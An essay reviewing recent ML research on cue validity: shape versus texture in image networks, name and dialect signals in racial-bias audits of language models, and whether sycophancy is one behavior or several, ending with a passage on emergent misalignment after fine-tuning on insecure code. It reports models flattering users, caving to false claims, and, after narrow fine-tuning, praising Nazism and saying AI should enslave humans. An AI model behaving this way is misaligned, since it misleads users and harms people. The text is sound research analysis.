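A comparison of reliance on shape and on texture assumes that each transformation removes its target, leaves everything else alone, and is about as strong as the other. Burgert and colleagues checked the first two on 800 images. They scored texture by the amount of fine detail and shape by how closely the edges matched those of the original. A score of 1 means no loss:

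| Transformation | Texture left | Shape left |
|---|---|---|
| Edge-preserving filter (the one used in the main test) | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary (Gaussian) blur | 0.35 | 0.66 |
| 36 squares shuffled | 1.00 | 0.18 |
| 36 squares rotated in place | 1.00 | 0.29 |

The filter removed half the texture and a fifth of the shape, while the shuffle removed four fifths of the shape. The network may have lost less accuracy with the filter partly because half the texture remained. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that neither feature disappears completely.

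The scores are also imperfect. The shape measures compare edges at the same place in both images, so an ear that moves intact to another corner counts as lost shape. They also don't separate global from local shape. The table has no row for the 9-square shuffle. The texture score can't exceed 1, so it would miss any fine detail that the shuffle added along the cuts. Such lines can affect a classifier even when nothing moves. When Burgert and colleagues drew only the boundaries of 64 squares on images, the older ResNet50's score fell to 54%. It fell to 7% when they shuffled the squares, so the lines explain only part of the drop.

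Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to put the two kinds of damage on one scale. Using a fixed set of simple image features, they measured how far apart the categories are compared with the spread within each category. Call this the separation:

damage = 1 − (separation after the change / separation before)

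They then compared blurring, which reduces texture, with warping, which distorts shape, at similar levels of damage. All five convolutional networks they tested kept less accuracy under blurring than under warping. This suggests that the networks rely more on texture than on shape, the reverse of what Burgert and colleagues found.

The criticism about unequal strength seems right, but I wouldn't call the reversal conclusive.

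Jiang and colleagues matched the strength of the transformations, but they also changed the transformations themselves. Ordinary blur removes about a third of the shape, by the measure in the table above. In a pilot test without matching, four of their five networks already lost more accuracy to blur than to warping, so the new transformations may explain much of the reversal. They acknowledge that the damage scale depends on which image features they used to build it.

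It is therefore still unclear whether these networks rely more on shape or on texture, and there may be no general answer without a natural unit for measuring each. Comparing people with networks is more reliable because it doesn't need such a unit. Both saw the same 36 shuffled squares, and people kept 76% of their accuracy while the older ResNet50 kept 28%.

Artificial images make it easier to control how informative each cue is. Kayyam (2026), in *CNNs Don't See Shape*, trained small networks to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so either shape or texture was enough to get every answer right. When Kayyam swapped the textures, the networks classified the images by texture, and they also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Kayyam attributes this to the architecture of convolutional networks. But Kayyam's non-convolutional networks also did better with texture alone,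 which suggests that the images or the training contributed.

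## Names and dialect as signals of race in tests of language models

A chatbot can't see its user, so an experimenter who wants to know how it treats Black users has to vary a signal of race in the prompt, such as a name. Like the "elephant texture" in the image experiments, the signal contains more than its label suggests. Recent audits found that the choice of signal can change both the size and the direction of a racial gap. It is therefore unclear whether these models respond to race itself, and whether that distinction matters for an audit.

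### The experiment with résumés

The usual design comes from labor economics. In *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) answered over 1,300 job ads in Boston and Chicago with nearly 5,000 invented résumés. They randomly gave half the résumés White-sounding names, such as Emily Walsh, and the other half Black-sounding names, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with White-sounding names got about one callback for every 10 sent, compared with about one for every 15 with Black-sounding names. Having a White-sounding name raised callbacks as much as eight more years of experience did.

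Since chance decided which résumé got which name, the names must have caused the gap. It is a further step to say that race caused it. The experiment estimates

E[callback | do(Black-sounding name)] − E[callback | do(White-sounding name)]

and this is the effect of perceived race only if names affect employers in no other way. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledged in a footnote that, strictly, their effects concern "the racial soundingness of names".

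"Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?" argues on two grounds against social class as the explanation for the lower callback rates of applicants with Black-sounding names. Callback rates for individual names had little to do with the education of the mothers who chose them. And an address in a wealthier neighborhood helped applicants with Black-sounding names no more than those with white-sounding names, although it should have helped them more if employers were worried about class.

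But employers go by what they believe about a name, not by birth records. Crabtree, Gaddis and colleagues (2022), in *Racially Distinctive Names Signal Both Race/Ethnicity and Social Class*, surveyed 11,530 people about 1,000 names. Respondents tended to assume that people with Black- or Hispanic-sounding names had less education and lower incomes. In one survey, respondents who were told the person's degree still placed people with Black-sounding names in a lower class, though the gap was much smaller for Ivy League graduates.

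Black-sounding names also differ in how clearly they signal race. Gaddis (2017), in *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?*, found that people were less likely to perceive Jalen and Nia as Black than DaShawn and Tanisha. More educated Black mothers tend to choose the first two names, and less educated ones the other two. So a researcher who picks the names that signal race most clearly will probably pick names that signal class too.

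### Names as a bundle

Language models seem to pick up the same bundle of signals from names. *AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) had four models screen job applicants, and had some of them also assess loans and emergency patients. Each profile came in six versions that differed only in the name, which signaled race and gender.

The researchers also asked ten volunteers what the 30 names conveyed. The volunteers identified the intended race every time, but they also took Black-sounding names to indicate lower status in 56% of ratings, and White-sounding names in none. They found the Black-sounding names less familiar and took people with Hispanic-sounding names to be foreign-born in 95% of ratings. When the researchers put similar questions to four language models, the models also identified race every time, but one rated 93% of the Black-sounding names as lower status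 and another rated none of them that way. The same list of names may therefore test the effects of race and class in one model and mostly race in another.

The models' decisions differed reliably between the groups in 4 of the 34 combinations of model, task and instructions. All four were in hiring, and in each one White men's names scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest group. Even this small effect is hard to attribute to race, because the volunteers had found the White men's names harder to pronounce than those of all but one of the other groups. When Morla and colleagues removed the names with the hardest surname, White men still came last in three of the four cases, which is weak evidence that pronunciation wasn't the reason.

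A model may also react to any change of name, whatever the names signal. *Token-Level Diagnostics for Name-Bias Audits in Late-Interaction Retrieval* (Kong, 2026) tested this in a retrieval model, which scores how well a document matches a query such as "Who is an experienced doctor?" In a small comparison, replacing a White-sounding name with a Black-sounding one changed the score by an average of 11.4%. Replacing "Emily" with an invented word such as "Zephyrox" changed it by 13.7%, and replacing one number with another changed it by 1.5%.

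An auditor who had tested only the real names could easily have taken the 11.4% for racial bias. But the control doesn't rule out bias, as Kong points out. An invented word changes the spelling and also removes a recognizable name, so it isn't a neutral edit. The percentages also ignore direction. If all the Black-sounding names lower the score by 11%, the average size of the change is 11% and so is the average racial gap. If half raise it by 11% and half lower it by 11%, the average size of the change is still 11%, but the average gap is zero.

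We need to know whether names from the same group move the score the same way. For the part of the score that comes from words like "who" and "is", Kong tried to predict the effect of each of 60 names from the effects of the other 59. The race and gender associated with a name accounted for about 11% of the variation, and short letter sequences accounted for about 13%. Gender alone accounted for about as much as either. Names with the same social association are often spelled similarly, so we can't tell from these figures whether the model responds to the association or the spelling.

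### Four signals of the same race

If race is the variable that matters, different signals of it should have similar effects. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, tested this with 14.8 million prompts and three models: LLaMA-3.1 8B, OLMo2-7B and GPT-5.2. The prompts asked whether to see a doctor about a symptom, what salary to request for a job, or whether an employer or someone else had broken the law. The researchers chose questions whose answers shouldn't depend on the user's race or gender, and signaled race in four ways:

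- *Names*: a note gives the user's first name, such as Tyrone. The names came from three separate lists.
- *Dialect*: the question is in African American Vernacular English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" becomes "I done had unexplained weight loss".
- *Dialog history*: an earlier conversation between a Black or White person and a chatbot comes before the question. These conversations came from two datasets.
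- *Explicit statement*: a note says, for example, that the user is a Black male.

For each prompt, they calculated how far a cue moved the answer:

shift = average answer with the cue − average answer without it

They then correlated the shifts across prompts. The correlation between two cues is high if both raise the answer most on the same prompts.

| Shifts compared | Average correlation |
|---|---|
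| Black and White, same cue | 0.98 |
| Same race, different kinds of cue | 0.66 |
| Same race, different lists of names | 0.99 |
| Same race, different sets of dialogs | 0.92 |
| Same race, names and explicit statement | 0.84 |
| Same race, dialog history and other kinds of cue | 0.7 |
| Same race, dialect and other kinds of cue | 0.49 |

Telling a model that the user is called Tyrone changes its answers in much the same way as telling it that the user is called Greg. Writing the question in dialect changes them in a rather different way. Tonneau and colleagues conclude that how a prompt signals race matters more than which race it signals.

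The models could treat Black and White users differently and still produce the 0.98 correlation, because a difference that is the same on every prompt doesn't affect the correlation. Suppose White-sounding names change the salary a model recommends by +$500, +$2,000 and −$1,000 on three prompts, and Black-sounding names change it by −$500, +$1,000 and −$2,000. The correlation is exactly 1, even though the recommended salary is $1,000 lower for the Black-sounding name on every prompt.

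The way the shifts are calculated may also inflate the highest correlations. Every shift for a prompt is a difference from the same answer without a cue, and that answer rests on one to three replies. If those replies happen to be low, every cue will seem to raise the answer. The answers with names are much steadier because they average over about 100 names for each race. A rough calculation suggests that if no cue had any effect and replies varied only by chance, two lists of names would still correlate at about 0.99, and names and dialect at about 0.7, since each prompt has only one version in dialect.

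The agreement between lists of names is therefore weak evidence that the names have a consistent effect. But dialect and dialog history each agree with the other cues less than they would by chance, and dialog history is also averaged over about 100 versions, so the finding that different kinds of cue have different effects seems reliable.

### Gaps that change direction

To measure bias, Tonneau and colleagues divided the average answer for Black users by the average for White users. For dialect, they compared the dialect version with the same question in standard English, with no other cue. They tested three models on three tasks, and in eight of the nine combinations, at least one cue favored Black users and another favored White users, both by more than the margin of error. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, for example, Black users got between 4% fewer and 2% more "yes" answers, depending on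 the cue.

Most of the gaps were only a few percent. One of the largest was in salary advice, where OLMo recommended a salary 8% lower when the user asked in dialect.

The researchers also estimate how often an audit with a single cue would mislead. In each case they took the conclusion that most cues supported, and found that individual cues led to a different conclusion 32.4% of the time. I would treat this figure as a measure of disagreement, not error, since the majority may be wrong. Three of the seven or eight cues in each case were lists of names, so names had extra influence on the majority conclusion.

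One reason for the disagreement is that some cues barely signal race to the models. When the researchers asked the models to guess the user's race, LLaMA and GPT-5.2 said "Black" for over 99% of the prompts that stated it. For prompts in dialect the figures were 14.5% and 9.7%. For names they ranged from about 5% to 36%, depending on the model and the list, and for dialog history they were below 2%. (The models in AgentFairBench recognized every name, but they saw first and last names together, with no other text.)

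OLMo never guessed "Black" from dialect, but dialect produced larger gaps in OLMo than in either of the other models. So a question's phrasing can change the advice even when the model gives no sign of having inferred race. The phrasing differs in several ways at once, including reading level. Dialect lowers a prompt's reading level, earlier dialogs raise it by about five school grades, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine cases. In LLaMA's legal advice, each extra grade went with a 2-point drop in the chance of a "yes".

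The model's guess about race usually predicted its advice better than the race the researchers had meant to signal did. This suggests that inferred race has some effect on the advice, but nobody intervened on the guess. The features of a prompt that led the model to guess "Black" may also have changed its advice directly.

A model can also infer something from a name without acting on it. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested eight models with Chilean surnames, some of which are typical of the country's elite. When asked to guess which kind of school or university a person had attended, Gemini 3.6 Flash put 62 percentage points more on the high-status options for elite surnames than for common ones. But when it scored otherwise identical applicants for jobs, fellowships and so on, the surnames made almost no difference. Models that associated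 surnames with status more strongly weren't reliably more biased in their decisions, though eight models are too few to rule out a link.

Stating race explicitly has a different weakness. Developers train models to be careful about race, so a model may respond more carefully when a prompt mentions race than when it contains only a name. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, Young and Matthews (2026) tested for this difference in advice about pain treatment. In their larger study, which covered 17 models in 24 configurations, none of 1,386 comparisons between patients showed a reliable difference, whether the prompt stated the patient's race and sex or only gave a name. They caution that their data can't exclude moderate differences in opioid decisions. The models differed widely from one another, recommending the high opioid dose for the same White male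 patient in anywhere from 6% to 93% of replies.

### The model's variable and the people affected

Tonneau and colleagues argue that apparent effects of race are better understood as responses to particular signals, such as names or dialect. On this view, race is the wrong variable for describing these models. "The user is Black" is ambiguous, like total cholesterol, because its effect depends on how the prompt conveys it. It is also a poor guide to individual cases, since OLMo gives the lower salary advice to a White user who writes in the dialect but not to a Black user who writes in standard English.

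A company that believed its model was biased by race, and tried to fix this by removing users' names from its prompts, would not help people who write in dialect.

The opposing view is that an audit is about harm to people, so we should choose categories that reveal that harm, even if the model draws different distinctions. If Black users get worse advice, they are harmed even if the model was responding to their grammar. Some American rules on discrimination take this approach. Under the four-fifths rule, as Morla and colleagues explain, an employer's hiring procedure comes under suspicion if it selects members of one group at less than 80% of the rate for the most successful group. New York City requires a yearly audit of automated hiring tools that reports such ratios by sex and by race or ethnicity. Neither calculation depends on which features of an application the software used.

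Each view seems right about the question it addresses. Suppose a model recommends a salary of $92,000 to anyone who asks in dialect and $100,000 to anyone who asks in standard English, and nothing else affects its recommendation. If half of its Black users and none of its White users ask in dialect, it recommends on average $4,000 less to Black users than to White users. If only a tenth of its Black users do, the gap is $800, and if none do, there is no gap. The model is the same in all three cases. We can describe its behavior using dialect alone, but to measure the harm we also need to know users' race and how people of each race write.

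More generally, if signals are all that matter and the two groups ask similar questions, then

gap = sum over signals of (share of Black users who send it − share of White users who send it) × average answer to it

An audit that changes the signals can measure the last term but not the shares. Tonneau and colleagues accept this and say that whether such responses add up to a disparity depends on how the signals are distributed among real users.

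Each view can also lead to a bad inference. A model that responds to dialect may still harm Black users as a group. And a gap between the results for Lakisha and Emily doesn't show that Black users in general get worse answers. Tonneau and colleagues used the 50 names from each list most strongly associated with each combination of race and gender, which is sensible if the aim is a clear signal, but many Black users have names that signal race weakly or not at all.

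We face a similar choice about whether to control for class. To test whether a model responds to race apart from class, we should compare names that suggest the same class. But we shouldn't control for class when measuring how Black applicants fare, because a model that marks down names it associates with poverty will mark down many Black applicants, who are harmed whether the cause is race or class.

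Testing several cues can help settle whether race is also a good variable for describing the model's behavior. Suppose names, dialect and explicit statements of race all moved the answers in the same direction, while invented names and informal English with no link to race did not. The first three cues have little in common except their association with Black people, so the simplest explanation would be that the model treats Black users differently because they are Black. The results from Tonneau and colleagues count against that explanation for the models and questions they studied.

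Someone who holds that the model responds to race could reply that the cues differ in strength. A name that rarely leads a model to infer that the user is Black should have a small effect even if the model is strongly biased. That could explain why some gaps are larger than others, but not why they change direction, since a weak signal of race should only shrink a gap. To explain the change in direction, they would have to say that something else in the cue, such as the reading level or the topic of an earlier conversation, outweighs the effect of race, which may well be true. An experimenter could test this by varying the reading level while keeping the stated race the same, and then doing the reverse.

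## Sycophancy: one behavior or several

Studies of sycophancy depend on how researchers describe an effect, much as audits of racial bias depend on how they describe a cause, such as race, dialect or a name. Roughly, a chatbot is sycophantic if it agrees with its users or flatters them more than it should. This includes both dropping a correct answer as soon as someone objects and calling a dull poem brilliant. If these behaviors have different causes, a remedy for one may not affect the other, and researchers couldn't see this from a single sycophancy score.

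### What researchers count

*What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 70 papers. In 44 of them, sycophancy included openly endorsing a user's factual or logical error. Only 12 included praise for the user's abilities, character or work. Model rankings depend on which behavior is tested. Google's Gemini was the most sycophantic model tested on SycEval, which measures whether models give in to factual objections. It was the least sycophantic on ELEPHANT, which measures emotional validation and unchallenged assumptions in replies to people who want advice.

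Ye and colleagues also surveyed 106 researchers. Of these, 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem, but they disagreed widely about which of 24 behaviors were examples of it. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the reliability of a single researcher's ratings was 0.18, while that of the average over all 106 was 0.96. The researchers therefore share a core idea of sycophancy but disagree about its limits. In *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), ordinary readers' ratings fell into three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. Higher ratings for excitement were associated with a good impression of the chatbot.

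Researchers can report different rates of sycophancy even from the same replies. In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) asked Gemma-3-4B, a small Google model, factual questions and then expressed polite doubt about each answer. The model went from right to wrong in 21% of cases and from wrong to right in 11%. The rate is 32% if both changes count as caving in, but 21% if only the harmful ones, from right to wrong, count. Genadi and colleagues divide the harmful changes by the number of cases in which the first answer was right, which gives about 41%.

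### Agreeing with 5 and agreeing with 6

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, asked whether models themselves separate some of these behaviors. They started with agreement. Suppose a user says what they believe 18 − 12 is, and asks the model for its view. There are four possibilities:

| | Model's answer is true | Model's answer is false |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement: both say 6 | Sycophantic agreement: both say 5 |
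| Model disagrees | Correct disagreement: user says 5, model says 6 | Incorrect disagreement: user says 6, model says 5 |

A model that would answer 5 anyway isn't sycophantic when it agrees with a user who says 5. So the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user stated no view. It had to assign the right answer at least 2.7 times the probability of the next most likely answer, and give the right answer in at least 40 of 50 sampled replies.

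They used arithmetic problems and eight sets of simple factual statements, such as which country a city is in. They added praise, such as "You are brilliant," to some replies. They also introduced the user as a mathematics professor, so that praise for solving 18 − 12 could hardly be sincere. As a control, they included lukewarm remarks with similar wording, such as "That's a passable question."

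They then found a direction for each behavior in the usual way, by taking the average activations over replies with the behavior and subtracting the average over all other replies.

The cosine of the angle between two directions measures how closely they line up. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In Qwen3-30B, a model from Alibaba, the cosine between the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement was about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. It fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered from layer 30. The cosine between the direction for praise and each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout.

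So the early layers seem to represent only that the reply agrees with the user. A classification test on Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model from Meta, was consistent with this. In early layers, the directions separated agreement from disagreement almost perfectly but distinguished sycophantic from genuine agreement only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. In late layers, they distinguished the two kinds of agreement 93% of the time. The pattern of cosines also appeared in four other models, with between 4 and 70 billion parameters.

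### Moving one behavior at a time

These differences could be present without affecting anything, so Vennemeyer and colleagues steered with each direction, at every layer in turn, and measured how much each behavior changed. These are averages over all layers, in percentage points:

| Model | Behavior steered | Change in that behavior | Largest change in another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
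| | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | Sycophantic agreement | 10.4 | 1.5 |
| | Genuine agreement | 4.1 | 0.2 |
| | Praise | 3.9 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

For the two kinds of agreement, this is weaker evidence of separate control than it seems. Because of the filter, the unsteered model agreed with practically every true claim and practically no false ones, so the researchers steered sycophantic agreement up and genuine agreement down. A model in which a single variable controlled both would give the same result. Increasing the variable would raise only sycophantic agreement, because genuine agreement was already at its maximum, and decreasing it would lower only genuine agreement, because sycophantic agreement was already near zero.

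Two other results are harder to explain if a single agreement variable controls all three behaviors. Before steering one behavior, the researchers removed from its direction whatever it shared with the directions for the other two. This should have removed any common agreement variable, but steering still worked and was still selective.

They also tested Qwen3-30B, this time without the filter, on questions that invite misconceptions, such as what lies beneath Denver's airport. The unsteered model agreed with a false claim in 49.8% of its replies and with a true one in 6.2%. Adding the genuine direction raised agreement with true claims by 2.9 points, to 9.1%, and agreement with false claims by only 0.9 points. Subtracting the sycophantic direction lowered agreement with false claims by 4.5 points, to 45.3%, and agreement with true claims by 0.2 points. The effects are small for steering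 at eight times the strength used in the main test, but they don't depend on floors and ceilings, because both rates started with room to rise or fall.

The evidence is mixed for longer conversations in which a user keeps pressing a false assumption. Over five turns, steering toward sycophantic agreement made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for steering toward genuine agreement. But the two had similar effects on the number of times the model changed its position, which rose by 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

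There is good evidence that praise is a separate behavior, but the measurement was artificial. The researchers made the model complete "you are" with an adjective and had a classifier judge whether the adjective was flattering. In their more natural tests, the model produced no flattery to reduce. They also counted all praise as sycophantic, because praise has no correct answer to check against, as 18 − 12 does. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026), by Vennemeyer and several co-authors, addresses that problem by judging praise against the quality of the user's contribution and the ability expected of that user. By that standard, GPT-5.4 praised excessively in 53.9% of cases on moral reasoning tasks.

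### Is it sycophancy, or agreement plus falsehood?

In this study, sycophantic agreement always ends in a false answer and genuine agreement in a true one. Suppose a network has no feature for sycophantic agreement. It has only one feature for whether the reply agrees with the user and another for whether the answer is true. Agreement adds a to the activations and disagreement subtracts it, while truth adds t and falsehood subtracts it. Let a and t be at right angles, with lengths A and T. If the four kinds of reply are equally common, the averaging method gives directions proportional to

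sycophantic agreement: a − t  
genuine agreement: a + t

and the cosine between them is (A² − T²) / (A² + T²).

The cosine is 0.99 when T is 7% of A and 0.07 when T is 93% of A. So this network would reproduce the main geometric result if its signal for truth started out faint and grew to be almost as strong as its signal for agreement.

It would reproduce the steering results too. Adding a − t pushes the model toward agreeing and toward saying something false. This raises sycophantic agreement, because both effects favor agreeing when the user's claim is false, but it barely changes genuine agreement, because the effects oppose each other when the claim is true. Removing the part that the two directions share wouldn't reveal that both are combinations of a and t, because a − t and a + t are almost at right angles when A and T are almost equal.

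Vennemeyer and colleagues say that how sycophantic agreement relates to honesty is still an open question. One could test this by computing a direction for truth from prompts in which the user makes no claim, removing it, and checking whether sycophantic and genuine agreement can still be distinguished. Genadi and colleagues found that their direction for giving in to doubt overlapped only a little with directions for truthfulness from earlier work. This suggests that the two kinds of agreement differ in more than truth, though a direction that mixed falsehood with deference would also overlap only partly with those directions.

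For many purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model has one variable here or a combination of two. A developer can reduce agreement with false claims while leaving agreement with true ones almost unchanged, so a single "agreement" category is too coarse.

A developer who computes the direction from the coarse category may lose this advantage. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, steered Llama-3-8B with the difference between all disagreement and all agreement. Buchan identified sycophantic topics by stating opposite opinions in separate conversations. The model usually agreed both that cats are better than dogs and that dogs are better than cats. Steering cut agreement on such topics by 89%, but it also cut agreement with true statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14%. Before steering, the model agreed at similar rates in both cases.

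The two kinds of agreement occupied different regions of the model's activations, yet the steering direction pointed equally toward both. Buchan concludes that a difference may be readable from activations without being controllable through them. This doesn't contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, who computed a separate direction for each kind. The different regions may also reflect subject matter, because the sycophantic topics were mostly matters of taste and the others were matters of fact.

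The effect of steering also depends on which part of the model researchers steer. Genadi and colleagues predicted with up to 99.6% accuracy whether Gemma-3-4B would give in to a user's objection, using the main activations that pass from layer to layer. Steering those activations raised the model's accuracy after the objection only from 42.6% to 46.9%, while steering a few attention heads (components that move information between positions in the text) raised it to 53.6%.

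### Three motives for giving in

Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divide sycophancy by motive instead of by what the model says. They propose three modes:

- *warm*: agreeing to preserve harmony (they call this passive affiliative);
- *ingratiating*: agreeing to win approval (strategic ingratiation);
- *conflict-avoidant*: agreeing for fear of a confrontation (defensive conflict-avoidant).

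They borrow the ingredients from a theory of human personality but don't claim that a model has these motives in any human sense.

The researchers used 948 short situations involving social pressure. In one, a respected doctor praises a patient who privately doubts her treatment. Gemma-2-9B responded to each situation in character, after reading a paragraph describing a warm, ingratiating, conflict-avoidant or neutral person. The researchers recorded the activations just before the reply and subtracted those for the neutral person in the same situation to isolate the effect of the character description. From layer 14 on, a probe identified every time whether the character was warm, ingratiating or conflict-avoidant.

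The replies were much harder to tell apart. In Sarah's case, all three sycophantic characters thanked the doctor and kept quiet about her doubts. The researchers asked another language model, GPT-4o-mini, to read each reply and choose which of five characters wrote it. The fifth character was blunt and never flattered. GPT-4o-mini was right 57.8% of the time and a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 57.5% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The overall figure overstates how well the judges told the other four characters apart, since GPT-4o-mini recognized the blunt one 92% of the time.

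It also scored the replies from 0 to 1:

| | Warm | Ingratiating | Conflict-avoidant | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.39 |
| Giving in to pressure | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Flattery | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.14 |
| Replies matched to the right character | 49% | 72% | 19% | 57% |

The right level of detail for a cause depends on the level of detail of the effect, so we can't say how many modes there are until we specify the output. The three modes have nearly the same effect on agreement, so under proportionality an explanation of agreement should merge them. Separating them would be like explaining the pigeon's peck by the exact shade of red. An explanation of flattery should keep them separate because their effects on it differ substantially.

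### Present, but used?

Perfect separation in the activations is weak evidence that the model itself uses the modes as categories. Every example of a mode followed the same paragraph of instructions, so a probe can separate the modes by detecting which paragraph came before the example. A probe might well separate two paraphrases of the warm description too.

Jain and colleagues therefore wrote 80 new scenarios with no character description. A new probe distinguished the three modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario. The warm scenarios involved a vulnerable person who wanted reassurance, the ingratiating ones a promotion or some other reward, and the conflict-avoidant ones a hostile person. A probe that detected only the kind of scenario would score just as well, regardless of how the model responded.

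A better test is to apply a probe trained on the character descriptions to the new scenarios. At layer 18, the probe at first did no better than chance (33%). When the researchers corrected for the overall shift that a character description causes, accuracy rose to 58.3% at that layer and reached 81.7% at layer 22. The two experiments therefore have something in common, which could be a mode of sycophancy or just the topic, since both the conflict-avoidant description and the hostile scenarios are about the risk of a backlash.

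The researchers also intervened on the model to test whether a mode's directions are sufficient and necessary. For sufficiency, they added the directions to a run with the neutral character and measured how much of the change in behavior this reproduced. For necessity, they removed the directions from a run with the sycophantic character. A necessity score of 0 means that the removal disturbed the model's next word no more than removing random directions did, and a score of 1 means that it disturbed the next word as much as wiping out the layer's output did.

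| | Warm | Ingratiating | Conflict-avoidant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency (8 directions, layer 18) | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| Necessity (32 directions, layer 22) | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |

The sufficiency figures for the warm and conflict-avoidant modes are averages of results that vary widely, with standard deviations of about 2.3, compared with 0.34 for the ingratiating mode. The average for the conflict-avoidant mode was 0.40 with eight directions and 1.53 with four.

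Even the 0.98 doesn't show that the distinction between modes matters, because the test compares an ingratiating character with a neutral one. All three modes push the activations partly in the same direction, so the added directions may mostly make the model sycophantic in general. To show separate control, the researchers would need to turn a warm reply into an ingratiating one and check that the flattery increased while the agreement stayed the same. They acknowledge that they haven't yet steered the model from one mode to another.

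The low necessity scores don't settle whether the model uses the differences between modes, because the researchers removed the directions at only one layer and one position, and later layers could still read the character description in the prompt. Jain and colleagues infer that the model stores the mode redundantly, which may be right. Nobody has shown that the model doesn't use these differences, but the evidence that it does is much weaker than Vennemeyer and colleagues' evidence about praise and agreement.

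### Different triggers, different remedies

Jain and colleagues argue against merging the modes because two models with the same sycophancy score could fail for different reasons, and a remedy that works for one might not work for the other, or might stop working in new situations. If so, how often a model agrees is the wrong effect to look at, because modes that produce the same amount of agreement today could respond differently to retraining.

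This is a good reason to keep the possibility open, and the rule of proportionality allows it, since a response to retraining is an effect like any other. But the evidence is limited. As the researchers expected, flattery and appeals to status produced the most sycophancy, especially from the ingratiating character. They had also listed moral pressure as a trigger for the conflict-avoidant mode, but it produced the least sycophancy in all three.

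For 26 of the 96 attention heads tested, disabling the head disrupted the warm mode more than the other two modes. No head was specific to either of those two. The researchers suggest repairing the warm mode through the 26 heads and using broader interventions on the other modes. But in the warm mode, disabling the ten most important heads together had only 4.4% of the effect of disabling the whole layer. The need for separate remedies is still a prediction, which could be tested by trying one remedy on all three modes.

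Both research teams also supplied the categories they later found. Jain and colleagues wrote the character descriptions, and Vennemeyer and colleagues wrote the grid and the compliments. Averaging the examples under each label produces one direction per label, however well the labels fit. Vennemeyer and colleagues split agreement by whether the claim was true but left praise whole, so we can't tell from their results whether the model would have split praise as well. They did find that the directions could be moved separately, which labels alone don't guarantee.

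One way to check a category is to test whether an intervention designed for it also affects cases outside it. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, ran this check on agreement with users' factual errors. They looked for weights that supported sycophantic answers in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and set 1,000 of them, out of billions, to zero. On the kinds of prompts used to choose the weights, this reduced the rate at which Llama gave in from 57.4% to 37.5%, while zeroing random weights of similar size had no effect.

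The models also became less willing to accept correct answers from experts and textbooks, although the examples used to choose the weights included no such sources. When the researchers chose weights again using only claims from reliable sources, 30% to 39% were the same as before. For comparison, two sets of weights chosen for sycophancy using different examples overlapped by 70% to 85%, while weights chosen for recalling facts overlapped with the sycophancy weights by about 1%.

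"Agrees with the user" may therefore be too narrow a category. The model may instead be responding to any claim in its prompt, giving more weight to claims that seem better supported. Results from frontier models are consistent with this. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time, but 27% when a credible source backed it. For Claude Sonnet 5, the rates were 78% and 98%. Telling the models that only a private grader would see their answers made little difference, which counts against the explanation that they were trying to please the user. Still, an unsupported claim influenced the models more when it came from the user than when it came from a neutral third party.

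Zeroing the weights had no consistent effect on overly positive feedback or emotional validation, which supports treating flattery as separate from giving in on facts. The two studies seem to conflict on agreement. Vennemeyer and colleagues reduced sycophantic agreement on the misconception questions with almost no loss of genuine agreement, while Shapira and colleagues, who looked at corrections separately, found that the model accepted fewer of them. But Vennemeyer and colleagues' reduction was only 4.5 points, and their figures don't separate true claims the model would have accepted anyway from true claims that corrected it. A developer who wants a chatbot to resist false claims and still accept corrections has to test it on questions it gets wrong on its own.

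## Training on narrow bad data: how broad is the behavior a model learns

Researchers can also find out which behaviors go together in a model by fine-tuning it on one narrow kind of bad behavior and looking for changes elsewhere. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on similar requests. But it also began to praise Nazi ideology, give illegal advice and assert that AI should enslave humans.

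Betley and colleagues measured this with eight open-ended questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A second model graded each answer for harm, and the researchers discarded incoherent answers. Misaligned answers are roughly those that are harmful or hostile to people. The fine-tuned model gave them 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

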